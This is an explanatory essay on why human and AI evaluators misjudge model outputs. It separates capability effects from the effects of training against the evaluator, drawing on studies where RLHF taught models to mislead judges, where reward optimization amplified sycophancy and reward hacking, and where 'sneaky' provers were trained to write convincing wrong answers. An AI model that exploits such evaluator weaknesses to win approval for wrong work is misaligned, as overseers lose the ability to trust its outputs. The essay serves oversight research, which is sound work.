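# Why evaluators misjudge AI outputs: model capability versus training against the evaluator

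## How evaluators judge AI outputs and how their errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write answers and programs faster than anyone can carefully check them. An evaluator, or judge, decides which of these outputs are correct. The evaluator is often a person with a few minutes per item, and increasingly another model. Developers use evaluators' verdicts to compare models and to train new ones.

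Evaluators make more mistakes on some models than on others. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's outputs before and after it was trained on a stand-in for human approval, and they accepted more of the wrong outputs after training. Such a difference could arise because the model is more competent than its judges, so that they cannot catch the mistakes it still makes. Or training on approval may have favored mistakes that look right. Some measures of error also change when the mix of right and wrong outputs changes, even if the judges judge exactly as before, and this can be mistaken for a change in the judges.

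### The four outcomes of a verdict

To count an evaluator's mistakes, researchers need a gold label, which is a trusted answer that does not come from that evaluator. Wen and colleagues took their gold labels from two existing test sets, QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY contains questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five readers with no time limit settled the right answer to each. APPS contains programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems and compared each solution's final answer with a reference answer. One limit of this comparison is that a solution counts as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so a judge who rejects it is counted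 as making an error.

Setting the verdict against the gold label gives four possible outcomes, which statisticians arrange in a confusion table:

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Evaluator rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, FP / (FP + TN). The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects, FN / (FN + TP). Overall error is the share of verdicts that disagree with the gold label. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator approves.

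The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Overall error and the approval rate are shares of all outputs, so they depend on how often the model is right as well as on how the evaluator judges.

### When the model changes and the judge does not

Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Developers replace a model that is right half the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and the judge keeps the same habits. Out of 100 outputs from each model:

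| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 40 | 72 |
| Correct, rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 76% |
| Overall error | 30% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The judge stayed the same, although the higher approval rate alone could suggest more leniency and the lower overall error alone could suggest better judgment. Overall error fell because this judge is more accurate on correct outputs than on wrong ones, and the new model produces more correct outputs. With a stricter judge, who approves 60% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, the same change of model raises overall error from 30% to 38%. So neither the approval rate nor overall error can measure a change in the judge.

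Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general formula:

approval rate = (share of correct outputs approved) × accuracy + (false positive rate) × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means the share of a model's outputs that are correct. When two models differ in accuracy and the judge's error rates are the same for both, the gap in their approval rates equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by a constant, which is the share of correct outputs approved minus the false positive rate. In the example this constant is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a 40-point gap in accuracy becomes a 16-point gap in approval. The judge understates the improvement but still approves the more accurate model more often.

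That guarantee no longer holds if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge that approves 90% of correct outputs and rejects 95% of wrong ones. A new version of a system raises the true pass rate by two points, to 65%. With the same error rates on both versions, the judge would register a gain of 1.7 points. If the judge is just three percentage points less likely to approve the new version's correct outputs, it registers a loss of a quarter of a point. Testing on more tasks does not fix this, because the distortion is systematic. Researchers can instead have people label a sample of outputs from both versions, then use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates on each.

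Researchers often want a single number for a judge's quality, but plain accuracy is a poor choice, as the example shows. Collot and colleagues describe two judges checking a set of items, 8.3% of which were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other caught 57%, but the second had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless items. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of correct outputs approved and the share of wrong outputs rejected. It does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong outputs, and for the judge in the table it is 70% with either model.

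Another common choice is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion table:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews coefficient equals 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts bear no relation to correctness. Kenton and colleagues track it during training and treat a fall as the sign that a model is exploiting its judge's errors. Lopsided data affects the coefficient less than it affects accuracy, but still affects it. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, constructed a case in which a classifier got worse on both positive and negative items from one test set to another, yet its coefficient rose only because the share of positive items differed. In the worked example, the coefficient drops from 0.41 to 0.28 though the judge is the same. Interpreting a fall during training therefore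 also requires the model's accuracy and the two error rates.

The false positive rate depends on both the judge and the set of wrong outputs being judged. Different models fail on different questions, and some failures are easier to spot than others. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### Poor discrimination and a leaning toward approval

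If the false positive rate has risen on the same questions, the judge may have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or it may be approving more answers of both kinds.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separately measures how well a judge can tell correct outputs from wrong ones and how readily the judge approves outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard account in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each AI output gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of correctness, and the judge approves the output if that impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Correct outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the distributions for correct and wrong outputs overlap, so any threshold lets through some wrong outputs and blocks some correct ones. Sensitivity is the distance between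 the two distributions. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires greater sensitivity.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers compute it from the two approval rates:

d′ = z(share of correct outputs approved) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for a judge with no leaning, negative for one who leans toward approval and positive for one who leans toward rejection. The judge in the worked example has a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.3, which means a modest ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and a slight lean toward approval.

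*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example of how easily sensitivity and response bias get confused. Two participants in a memory test are about equally able to tell faces shown earlier from new ones (d′ is about 2 for both), but B says yes more readily than A. A recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new ones. B recognizes 98% of the old faces but also claims to have seen half of the new ones. A therefore gets 84% of all answers right and B only 74%, which makes A's memory seem better.

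The right remedy for an evaluator's errors depends on whether criterion or sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a drifting criterion, and remedies that work for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems. In studies of AI judges, a rise in the false positive rate is ambiguous on its own. If the judge also approved more of the correct outputs, it may only have become more willing to approve. If its approval rate for correct outputs stayed the same or fell, it got worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

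The measure d′ is independent of the judge's leaning only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Graded confidence ratings can test whether they are, but a set of yes-or-no verdicts cannot.

The other caution is that c can change because the outputs look different to the judge, even if the judge's standard stays the same. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows this by simulation. Simulated observers sorted lines into long and short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The illusion changed only the apparent length of the lines, not the observers' threshold, yet c shifted and d′ did not change. Similarly, if all of a model's outputs become more polished, judges may approve more of both the right and the wrong ones without changing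 their standard, and c would shift because the outputs changed.

### How verdicts shape what a model produces

Evaluators' errors would matter less if verdicts only went into reports. Developers also feed them back into the models, by several routes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a separate reward model to imitate those judgments. The developers then adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the full process, which begins with instruction tuning, or training on examples of instructions and good responses.

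In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favorable votes became the reward. The judge was frozen, meaning it did not change while the other model trained. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a reference or whether a program passes its tests. Kenton and colleagues also ran RLVR as a benchmark for how well training could go without a fallible judge.

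In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N outputs for the same task and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, without changing any model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a simple variant in which the evaluator only accepts or rejects. With few outputs, the results are nearly as good as if the evaluator never accepted a wrong one, but with many, the success rate reaches a ceiling that depends on the false positive rate. For example, if the model is right half the time on a task, the judge from the worked example accepts 60 of every 100 outputs, and 40 of those 60 are correct. If the outputs are independent, the chance of ending up with a correct accepted output is 40% with one output and can never exceed 67%, however many the developer draws.

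Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward that are easily confused. The oracle reward follows the gold label and represents what the developers actually want. The human reward is the judgment of an ordinary evaluator, usually one person with limited time. The proxy reward is an automatic imitation of that human judgment, which developers need because RLHF requires far more judgments than people can supply.

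In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the oracle reward depended on passing every test, and the human reward was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes to examine the program. To build the proxy, the researchers first watched how such evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore had the proxy reward any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the oracle reward's 0.49. The proxy also left difficult inputs unchecked, as the evaluators tended to do.

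RLVR trains on the oracle reward, or the closest approximation an automatic check can provide. RLHF trains on the proxy reward, not on the judgments of the people who later evaluate the model. As Wen and colleagues point out, this makes misleading people harder than gaming the proxy, because a trick must both raise the proxy reward and work on a human reader.

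## The two causes defined

New models usually differ from old ones in both competence and how much they were trained on evaluators' approval. Separating these two causes of evaluator error requires asking what the false positive rate would have been if only one had changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a standard definition of a cause, in which X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it affects Y only through X. A drug trial can fail this condition through the placebo effect, when patients recover because they took a pill and not because of what was in it. Replacing a model with a larger one that has also had more training on human ratings fails it too, because the extra training could itself change how often evaluators misjudge the outputs.

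The definitions used here hold the tasks and the evaluator fixed and let two things vary. Capability is how well a model can do the task itself, measured against gold labels. The training signal is either the oracle reward or the evaluator's approval, usually by way of a proxy reward. With FPR for the false positive rate:

- capability effect = FPR(stronger, oracle) − FPR(weaker, oracle)
- optimization effect = FPR(weaker, approval) − FPR(weaker, oracle)
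- interaction = FPR(stronger, approval) − FPR(stronger, oracle) − FPR(weaker, approval) + FPR(weaker, oracle)

The capability effect uses the oracle reward in both terms because a wrong answer that looks right receives no reward under it. The optimization effect compares approval training with oracle training rather than with no training, because a comparison with no training would also include the general effects of further training. The same definitions work for the false negative rate.

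### A worked example

The rates in this table are invented:

| | Oracle reward | Evaluator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 45% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 70% |

Greater capability alone raises the false positive rate from 30% to 40%, so the capability effect is 10 percentage points. Training on approval without greater capability raises it from 30% to 45%, so the optimization effect is 15 points. The stronger model trained on approval has a rate of 70%, which is 15 points higher than the 55% expected from adding the two effects. This difference is the interaction.

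VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, split the joint effect of two exposures on a disease in the same way. The interaction needs its own entry because otherwise the split depends on which change is counted first. If capability rises first, it accounts for 10 of the 40 points and approval training for 30. If approval training comes first, it accounts for 15 and capability for 25. The share of the error due to approval training therefore has no single value here, even though all four rates are definite.

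The size and sign of an interaction also depend on whether one adds or multiplies the effects. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a joint risk of about 1.5%, well below the actual figure, while multiplying them predicts about 5.8%, which is above it. In the invented table, multiplication predicts 60%, so the interaction is positive on both scales but looks smaller on the multiplicative one. Whenever both factors have some effect, they interact on at least one scale, so reporting only that an interaction exists is not very informative. Percentage points are the more useful scale for evaluator error because they measure how many more wrong outputs get through.

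The interaction between capability and training is not necessarily positive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how optimizing a reward changes the chance that a model endorses a user's false belief. The change scales with p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model endorses the belief before optimization. If the model is already confident of the right answer, the change is almost zero because there are few agreeing responses to amplify. A more capable model could therefore be harder to push into this mistake.

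### What has to stay fixed

Oracle training tends to make a model better at the task, as Wen and colleagues found, so testing the effect of the training signal at fixed capability requires models of similar accuracy. Accuracy can also understate capability. If a model knows the right answer but goes along with a user's wrong one, its response is marked wrong against the gold label. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such cases from "competency failures", which occur even when the user has expressed no belief. The definitions above therefore refer to accuracy measured without any cue about what the user believes.

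Another difficulty is that developers can raise capability in several ways, for instance with more training data, a larger model or more time to reason, and each may affect judges differently. Some statisticians and epidemiologists, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, regard a causal claim as unclear when "manipulating" the cause could mean several things with different results. Weight loss is an everyday example, since losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness have different effects on health. The remedy is to name the manipulation. "Ten times the computing power in pretraining", for example, is much more definite than "more capability". (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

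A model's reputation can also affect how people judge its outputs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of their two studies, participants grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. If people know that a new model is more capable, they may check it less carefully and accept its wrong outputs more often, even if those outputs are no more convincing in themselves. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model would count this as part of the capability effect, because they want to know the total effect. But a researcher who wants to study only the outputs should hide which model wrote them, as Wen and colleagues did.

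### Task difficulty

Difficulty is a property of the question and doesn't depend on which model answers it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measures difficulty by counting carrying operations for addition and letters for anagrams. It then converts the counts to a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates how often people expect an average person to fail. The anagram "efe" scores 18 and a sixteen-letter one scores 97. Evaluators are concerned with how hard an answer is to check, which can be quite different from how hard it is to find. A long anagram is hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters.

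Even with a fixed set of tasks, difficulty can affect the false positive rate, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions. Suppose a judge approves 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them. A weaker model gets 30 easy and 40 hard questions wrong, and the judge approves 30 of those 70 answers, or 43%. A stronger model gets 5 of those easy questions and 30 of those hard ones wrong, and the judge approves 19 of the 35 answers, or 54%. The rate rises by 11 points although no wrong answer became more convincing. On the 35 questions that both models get wrong, the judge approves 54% of each model's answers.

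The 11 points do result from greater capability, and they matter to anyone who relies on the judge. But they do not show that the stronger model writes more persuasive mistakes. A study can report both the rate on all wrong outputs and the rate on shared failures only, which Wen and colleagues used.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model trained only on the oracle reward writes a correct proof, and its reader rejects it because it is too long to follow. Approval training cannot have caused this false negative, since the model had none. Capability caused it if a weaker model that proved the theorem would have written a proof the reader could follow, perhaps by spelling out steps that the stronger model skips. If every proof of the theorem is that long, the difficulty of the task caused it, and the reader would have rejected any model's proof.

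A model never trained on ratings can also write a fluent essay with a false conclusion, and readers who take good prose as a sign of knowledge may approve it. This is not an optimization effect unless developers used people's ratings to choose the model's training text. It is a capability effect if the essays became more convincing as the model became more accurate. If only the prose improved, for example because the style of the training text changed, neither cause as defined explains the error.

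A lab that avoids training on ratings still optimizes against an evaluator if it saves ten versions of its model during training, shows them to raters and releases the one they like best. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring outputs, much as training does, and choosing among whole models is also selection. The optimization pressure is probably slight with only ten candidates. The lab could measure its effect by comparing the raters' favorite with a version it picked without them. The two versions would need to be equally accurate, because raters may also have preferred the favorite for being right more often.

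Rater approval can also shape a model indirectly. Developers often train one model to imitate another's outputs, and if the other model went through RLHF, the imitator may pick up its convincing mistakes even if no rater ever saw the imitator's work. The right comparison is an imitator whose teacher trained on the oracle reward. If judges make fewer errors on that model's outputs, the difference is an optimization effect that the first imitator inherited. An experimenter therefore needs more than a model's own training record to place it in the oracle column.

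The hardest case to classify is a persuasive skill that a model learned in pretraining, from text people wrote to persuade each other. The model may not use the skill until training on approval rewards it. If the same pretrained model would have used the skill less after oracle training, the resulting difference in evaluator errors is an optimization effect, even though the skill came from pretraining. If a weaker pretrained model would have had no such skill, the case also contributes to the interaction.

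All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong, and a judge approves 30% of its wrong answers. A developer draws four answers and keeps one that the judge approves, if there is one. If the draws are independent, the chance of ending up with an approved wrong answer rises from 30% to 76%. The model has not changed, and a developer who wanted only correct answers would have followed the same procedure. Wen and colleagues likewise used an ordinary training process and never instructed their models to mislead.

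### Two arguments for a single cause

One common argument puts the blame on capability:

1. Evaluators make more errors on newer generations of models.
2. Newer generations are more capable.
3. So greater capability causes the additional errors.

Zhou and colleagues studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, and their results might seem to support this. Early models often gave no usable answer. Later models were right more often, but they also gave many more plausible but wrong answers. People who checked the outputs frequently accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognize as hard.

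Premise 1 is ambiguous, however. Suppose an old model answers 30 of 100 questions wrongly and avoids another 50, while a new one answers 45 wrongly and avoids only 5. A judge who approves 40% of wrong answers will approve 12 from the old model and 18 from the new one. The number of wrong answers approved has risen by half, but the false positive rate is still 40%. The increase may matter in practice, because users are worse off with 18 approved wrong answers than with 12, but it does not mean that wrong answers have become harder to spot.

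Even if the rate did rise, the conclusion would not follow, because capability and training on approval increased together across the generations. Zhou and colleagues list how developers trained each model. The original GPT-3 models of 2020 had no training on human feedback. Their first successors learned from human-written demonstrations and from model outputs picked for quality, which is already a form of selection. Developers then used RLHF, and added further safety training for GPT-4.

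The tasks also changed. Zhou and colleagues point out that early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Once models could add very long numbers, people might start to use them as calculators and run into the mistakes that remained. If evaluators see harder tasks with each generation of models, they can make more errors even when a given mistake is no more convincing than before.

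To avoid this confounding, Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models. The models in each pair shared their pretraining, but one was also trained to follow instructions. At a given scale, the instruction-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. This comparison is much better than one between generations, but it does not measure the optimization effect, because six of the pairs are BLOOM models whose additional training used no human feedback, and because the study compared the models' answers rather than how people judged them.

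Differences in training can also hide an effect of capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far British adults' opinions moved when models argued for political positions in conversation with them. Among models that the researchers had trained identically after pretraining, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an extra 1.8 percentage points of persuasion. Among models as their developers had released them, with different and undisclosed training, the estimate was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

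The opposite argument puts the blame on RLHF:

1. RLHF raised the false positive rate in experiments that kept the tasks, the starting model and the pool of evaluators the same.
2. The models barely became more accurate, so capability cannot explain the rise.
3. So evaluator error is an artifact of RLHF and would disappear without it.

Wen and colleagues' results support both premises for the models they trained. The premises imply an optimization effect at one level of capability, which is the rise from 30% to 45% along the top row of the invented table. They do not establish what happens in the oracle column, where the rate rises to 40% without any training on approval. The error would not disappear without RLHF, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators already approved between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs before it.

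There is also some reason to expect a capability effect. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. An evaluator who loses that advantage has fewer ways to notice a mistake, however the model was trained.

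Another weakness of comparing a model before and after RLHF is that two things change at once. The model receives more training, and that training rewards approval. To separate these effects, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, and the false positive rate rose much less. Most of the rise under RLHF therefore probably came from the approval reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

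### If persuading is itself a capability

One objection to this distinction is that it may seem impossible to change one cause without changing the other. Persuasion is a capability, so a model that improves in general will probably become more persuasive. Training on approval also works, at least in part, by making a model more persuasive.

The objection uses a broader meaning of "capability" than the one used here, which covers only how well a model does the task. Persuasiveness is better understood as a step between either cause and the evaluator's error. An intervention may change such a step and still be surgical. The conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require an intervention to leave other causes of the outcome unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention to the outcome. Smoking and asbestos both cause cancer by damaging the lungs, but epidemiologists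 can still tell smokers from people who have worked with asbestos.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that researchers can change the two causes separately. They varied scale while holding later training constant, and they also varied how replies were selected while keeping the model the same. To select replies, they trained a reward model to predict how much each one would change a person's opinion. The language model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and they sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On average, this added 2.3 percentage points of persuasion for two open models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. It raised the smaller model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

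They also compared two releases of GPT-4o thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, whereas their fitted curve predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. These figures measure changes in political opinion, which has no gold label, so they can't be used to estimate the capability or optimization effect. But the comparison is evidence against the claim that nobody could vary one factor without the other.

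The effects may well be entangled, because a skilled model gets more out of training on approval. The interaction measures this, but an interaction can arise even when neither factor alters how the other works. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the probability of stage one, and another raises the probability of stage two to 5%. The risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one of them, and 0.10% with both. Adding the separate effects to the baseline would give only 0.06%, so the exposures interact, although neither affects the other's stage. Approval of a wrong output could work similarly if the model must first produce a mistake without obvious flaws and then present it persuasively.

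The objection does leave a practical problem. On some tasks experts need days to establish a gold label, so researchers can score a small test set but can't train a strong model on the oracle reward. The capability effect on such tasks still has a definite meaning, even though researchers can't measure it directly. Similarly, nobody can change the moon's gravity alone, but physicists can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would change if it were different. There is no comparable theory of how evaluators err, so researchers have to extrapolate from tasks where gold labels are easier to obtain.

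## Errors caused by capability alone

School and competition mathematics is well suited to studying the capability effect because final answers can be checked automatically with almost no effort. Researchers can train a model on correctness alone and then test whether people or other models judge its solutions less accurately than before. There are several reasons to expect this. The model's solutions may rely on knowledge its judges lack, and its remaining mistakes may be subtler. Judges may come to trust the model and stop checking. Its written solutions may also drift toward a style that nobody else can follow.

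### Knowledge that the judge lacks

A judge who already knows the answer to a question can grade any model's answer without following its reasoning. This advantage probably explains part of the success of the human-model teams in an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), which Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model helped.

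Recchia and colleagues infer from the transcripts that people may have answered at once when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This evidence is indirect, since people presumably also talk for longer about harder questions. Reading-comprehension questions in the same experiment showed no such difference in message counts.

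A judge's ignorance causes false positives when the judge cannot tell that a stated fact is wrong, and false negatives when the judge solves the problem incorrectly and rejects a correct answer that differs from its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, observed such false negatives in models acting as judges, which tended to solve each problem themselves and compare results. The models rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of these wrongful rejections.

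Difficulty causes judges to reject more correct answers, so their false negative rate can rise when a stronger model solves more of the hard questions. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers to easy questions and 60% of correct answers to hard ones. A weaker model gets 80 easy and 10 hard questions right, and the judge rejects 12 of those 90 answers, or 13%. A stronger model gets 100 easy and 60 hard questions right, and the judge rejects 34 of those 160 answers, or 21%. The rate rises even though the judge's approval rates for easy and hard questions stay the same.

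### Subtler mistakes

In the main experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judged one another's solutions. The researchers measured false positives, meaning wrong solutions that a judge accepted, only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so that the solvers could be compared fairly. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges. Judges also accepted correct solutions from stronger models slightly more readily, so subtler mistakes raise false positives but not false negatives.

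The solutions suggest an explanation. Weaker solvers often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge an easy reason to reject their work. A stronger solver might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A separate AI judge that looked for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, found fewer in the work of stronger solvers. GPT-4o filtered out wrong solutions more effectively than a 7-billion-parameter judge, but its advantage shrank as the solvers became stronger.

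These figures do not isolate the effect of capability, because the 15 models came from several developers and were trained differently after pretraining. Some of the difference between Llama and Qwen could come from optimization rather than capability.

Mistakes in the gold labels also distort the comparison, especially for stronger models. Suppose the labels mark 1% of correct solutions as wrong. Among the solutions labeled wrong, about 1% are actually correct for a model that is right half the time, compared with 16% for a model that is right 95% of the time. A judge who approves these correct solutions is right, but the approvals count as false positives. With these invented numbers, the distortion is still much smaller than the 51-point gap between the two solvers.

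Recchia and colleagues cite related evidence from debate research. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models of different strengths act as consultants, each arguing to a judge for a single answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In such experiments, researchers usually assign the answer each consultant defends, and half the time it is wrong. If Khan and colleagues did this, the judges' lower accuracy can't be explained by stronger consultants making their errors on harder questions. However, defending an assigned wrong answer is different from giving one by mistake.

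### Trust that turns into deference

A judge who knows that a model is nearly always right has good reason to approve its outputs more readily. Suppose the judge wants to make as few errors as possible, whether wrong approvals or wrong rejections. According to signal detection theory, the judge should then approve an output if correct outputs are more than (1 − a)/a times as likely as wrong ones to give the same impression, where a is the model's accuracy. This threshold is 1 if the model is right half the time and 1/19 if it is right 95% of the time.

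For a judge with a d′ of 1.1, like the one in the first worked example, the consequences are drastic:

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 29% | 98% |
| False negative rate | 29% | less than 0.1% |
| Overall error | 29% | 5% |

The judge can tell correct outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but it now approves almost everything. This deference raises false positives and lowers false negatives, leaving overall error about where it would be if the judge approved every output without reading it. Deference is a sensible policy if a wrongful approval is no worse than a wrongful rejection, but a poor one if the judge's job is to catch the rare dangerous mistake.

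Recchia and colleagues found in their first study that people defer to models. They asked 192 people to answer two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its direct answers were correct on three of each person's four questions. On average, the probability that participants assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They also moved toward its wrong answers, though by less. Their final accuracy was 71%, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by copying the model.

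Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions that the model got wrong, but not overall. In 72 conversations across the study, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw such consistent errors in their stronger solvers.

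In the second study, people had web access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Again, 75% of the answers were correct. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, and ten people who saw no AI answers also scored 73%.

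In this study, doing research made people more confident even in the model's wrong answers. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have grown more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one.

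The two studies do not show that deference grows with capability, because the models' accuracy was 75% throughout. Both models had also been trained with RLHF, which may have made their wrong answers more convincing.

### Solutions that readers cannot follow

Training on correctness can also reduce legibility, which is how easily a given evaluator can check whether an output is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran the first clear experiment on this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which had already learned from human-written mathematics, on grade-school word problems. An automatic grader checked only the final answer, so the reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the solution. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions became longer because it started solving each problem in several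 ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then showed contractors solutions from the starting model and from the same model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they never learned whether they had judged correctly. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

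Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them. They were noticeably less accurate and slower with the trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on questions that the model solved unreliably, where users most need a good judge because the model's answer could easily be wrong.

The reward did not include any evaluator's approval, so training against the evaluator cannot have caused the decline. A change in the proportion of correct solutions cannot have caused it either, because the researchers kept correct and incorrect solutions balanced.

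Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' overall accuracy but not the two error rates, though the design allows both kinds of error. Contractors had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. Rejecting a garbled solution that ended with the right number counted as a false negative. Contractors who ran out of time had to guess, which can produce either error.

The time limit also makes the result harder to generalize. A reader with 45 seconds can check a smaller share of a long solution than of a short one, so some of the decline may be due to length rather than confusing reasoning. With an hour per solution, the contractors might have done much better.

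### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also developed checkability training, a method meant to improve accuracy without losing legibility. A prover model writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier model scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

The prover alternates between two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write wrong solutions that convince it. If a solution scores above the average for its problem, the reward depends on the margin:

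| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | plus the margin | minus the margin |
| Sneaky role | minus the margin | plus the margin |

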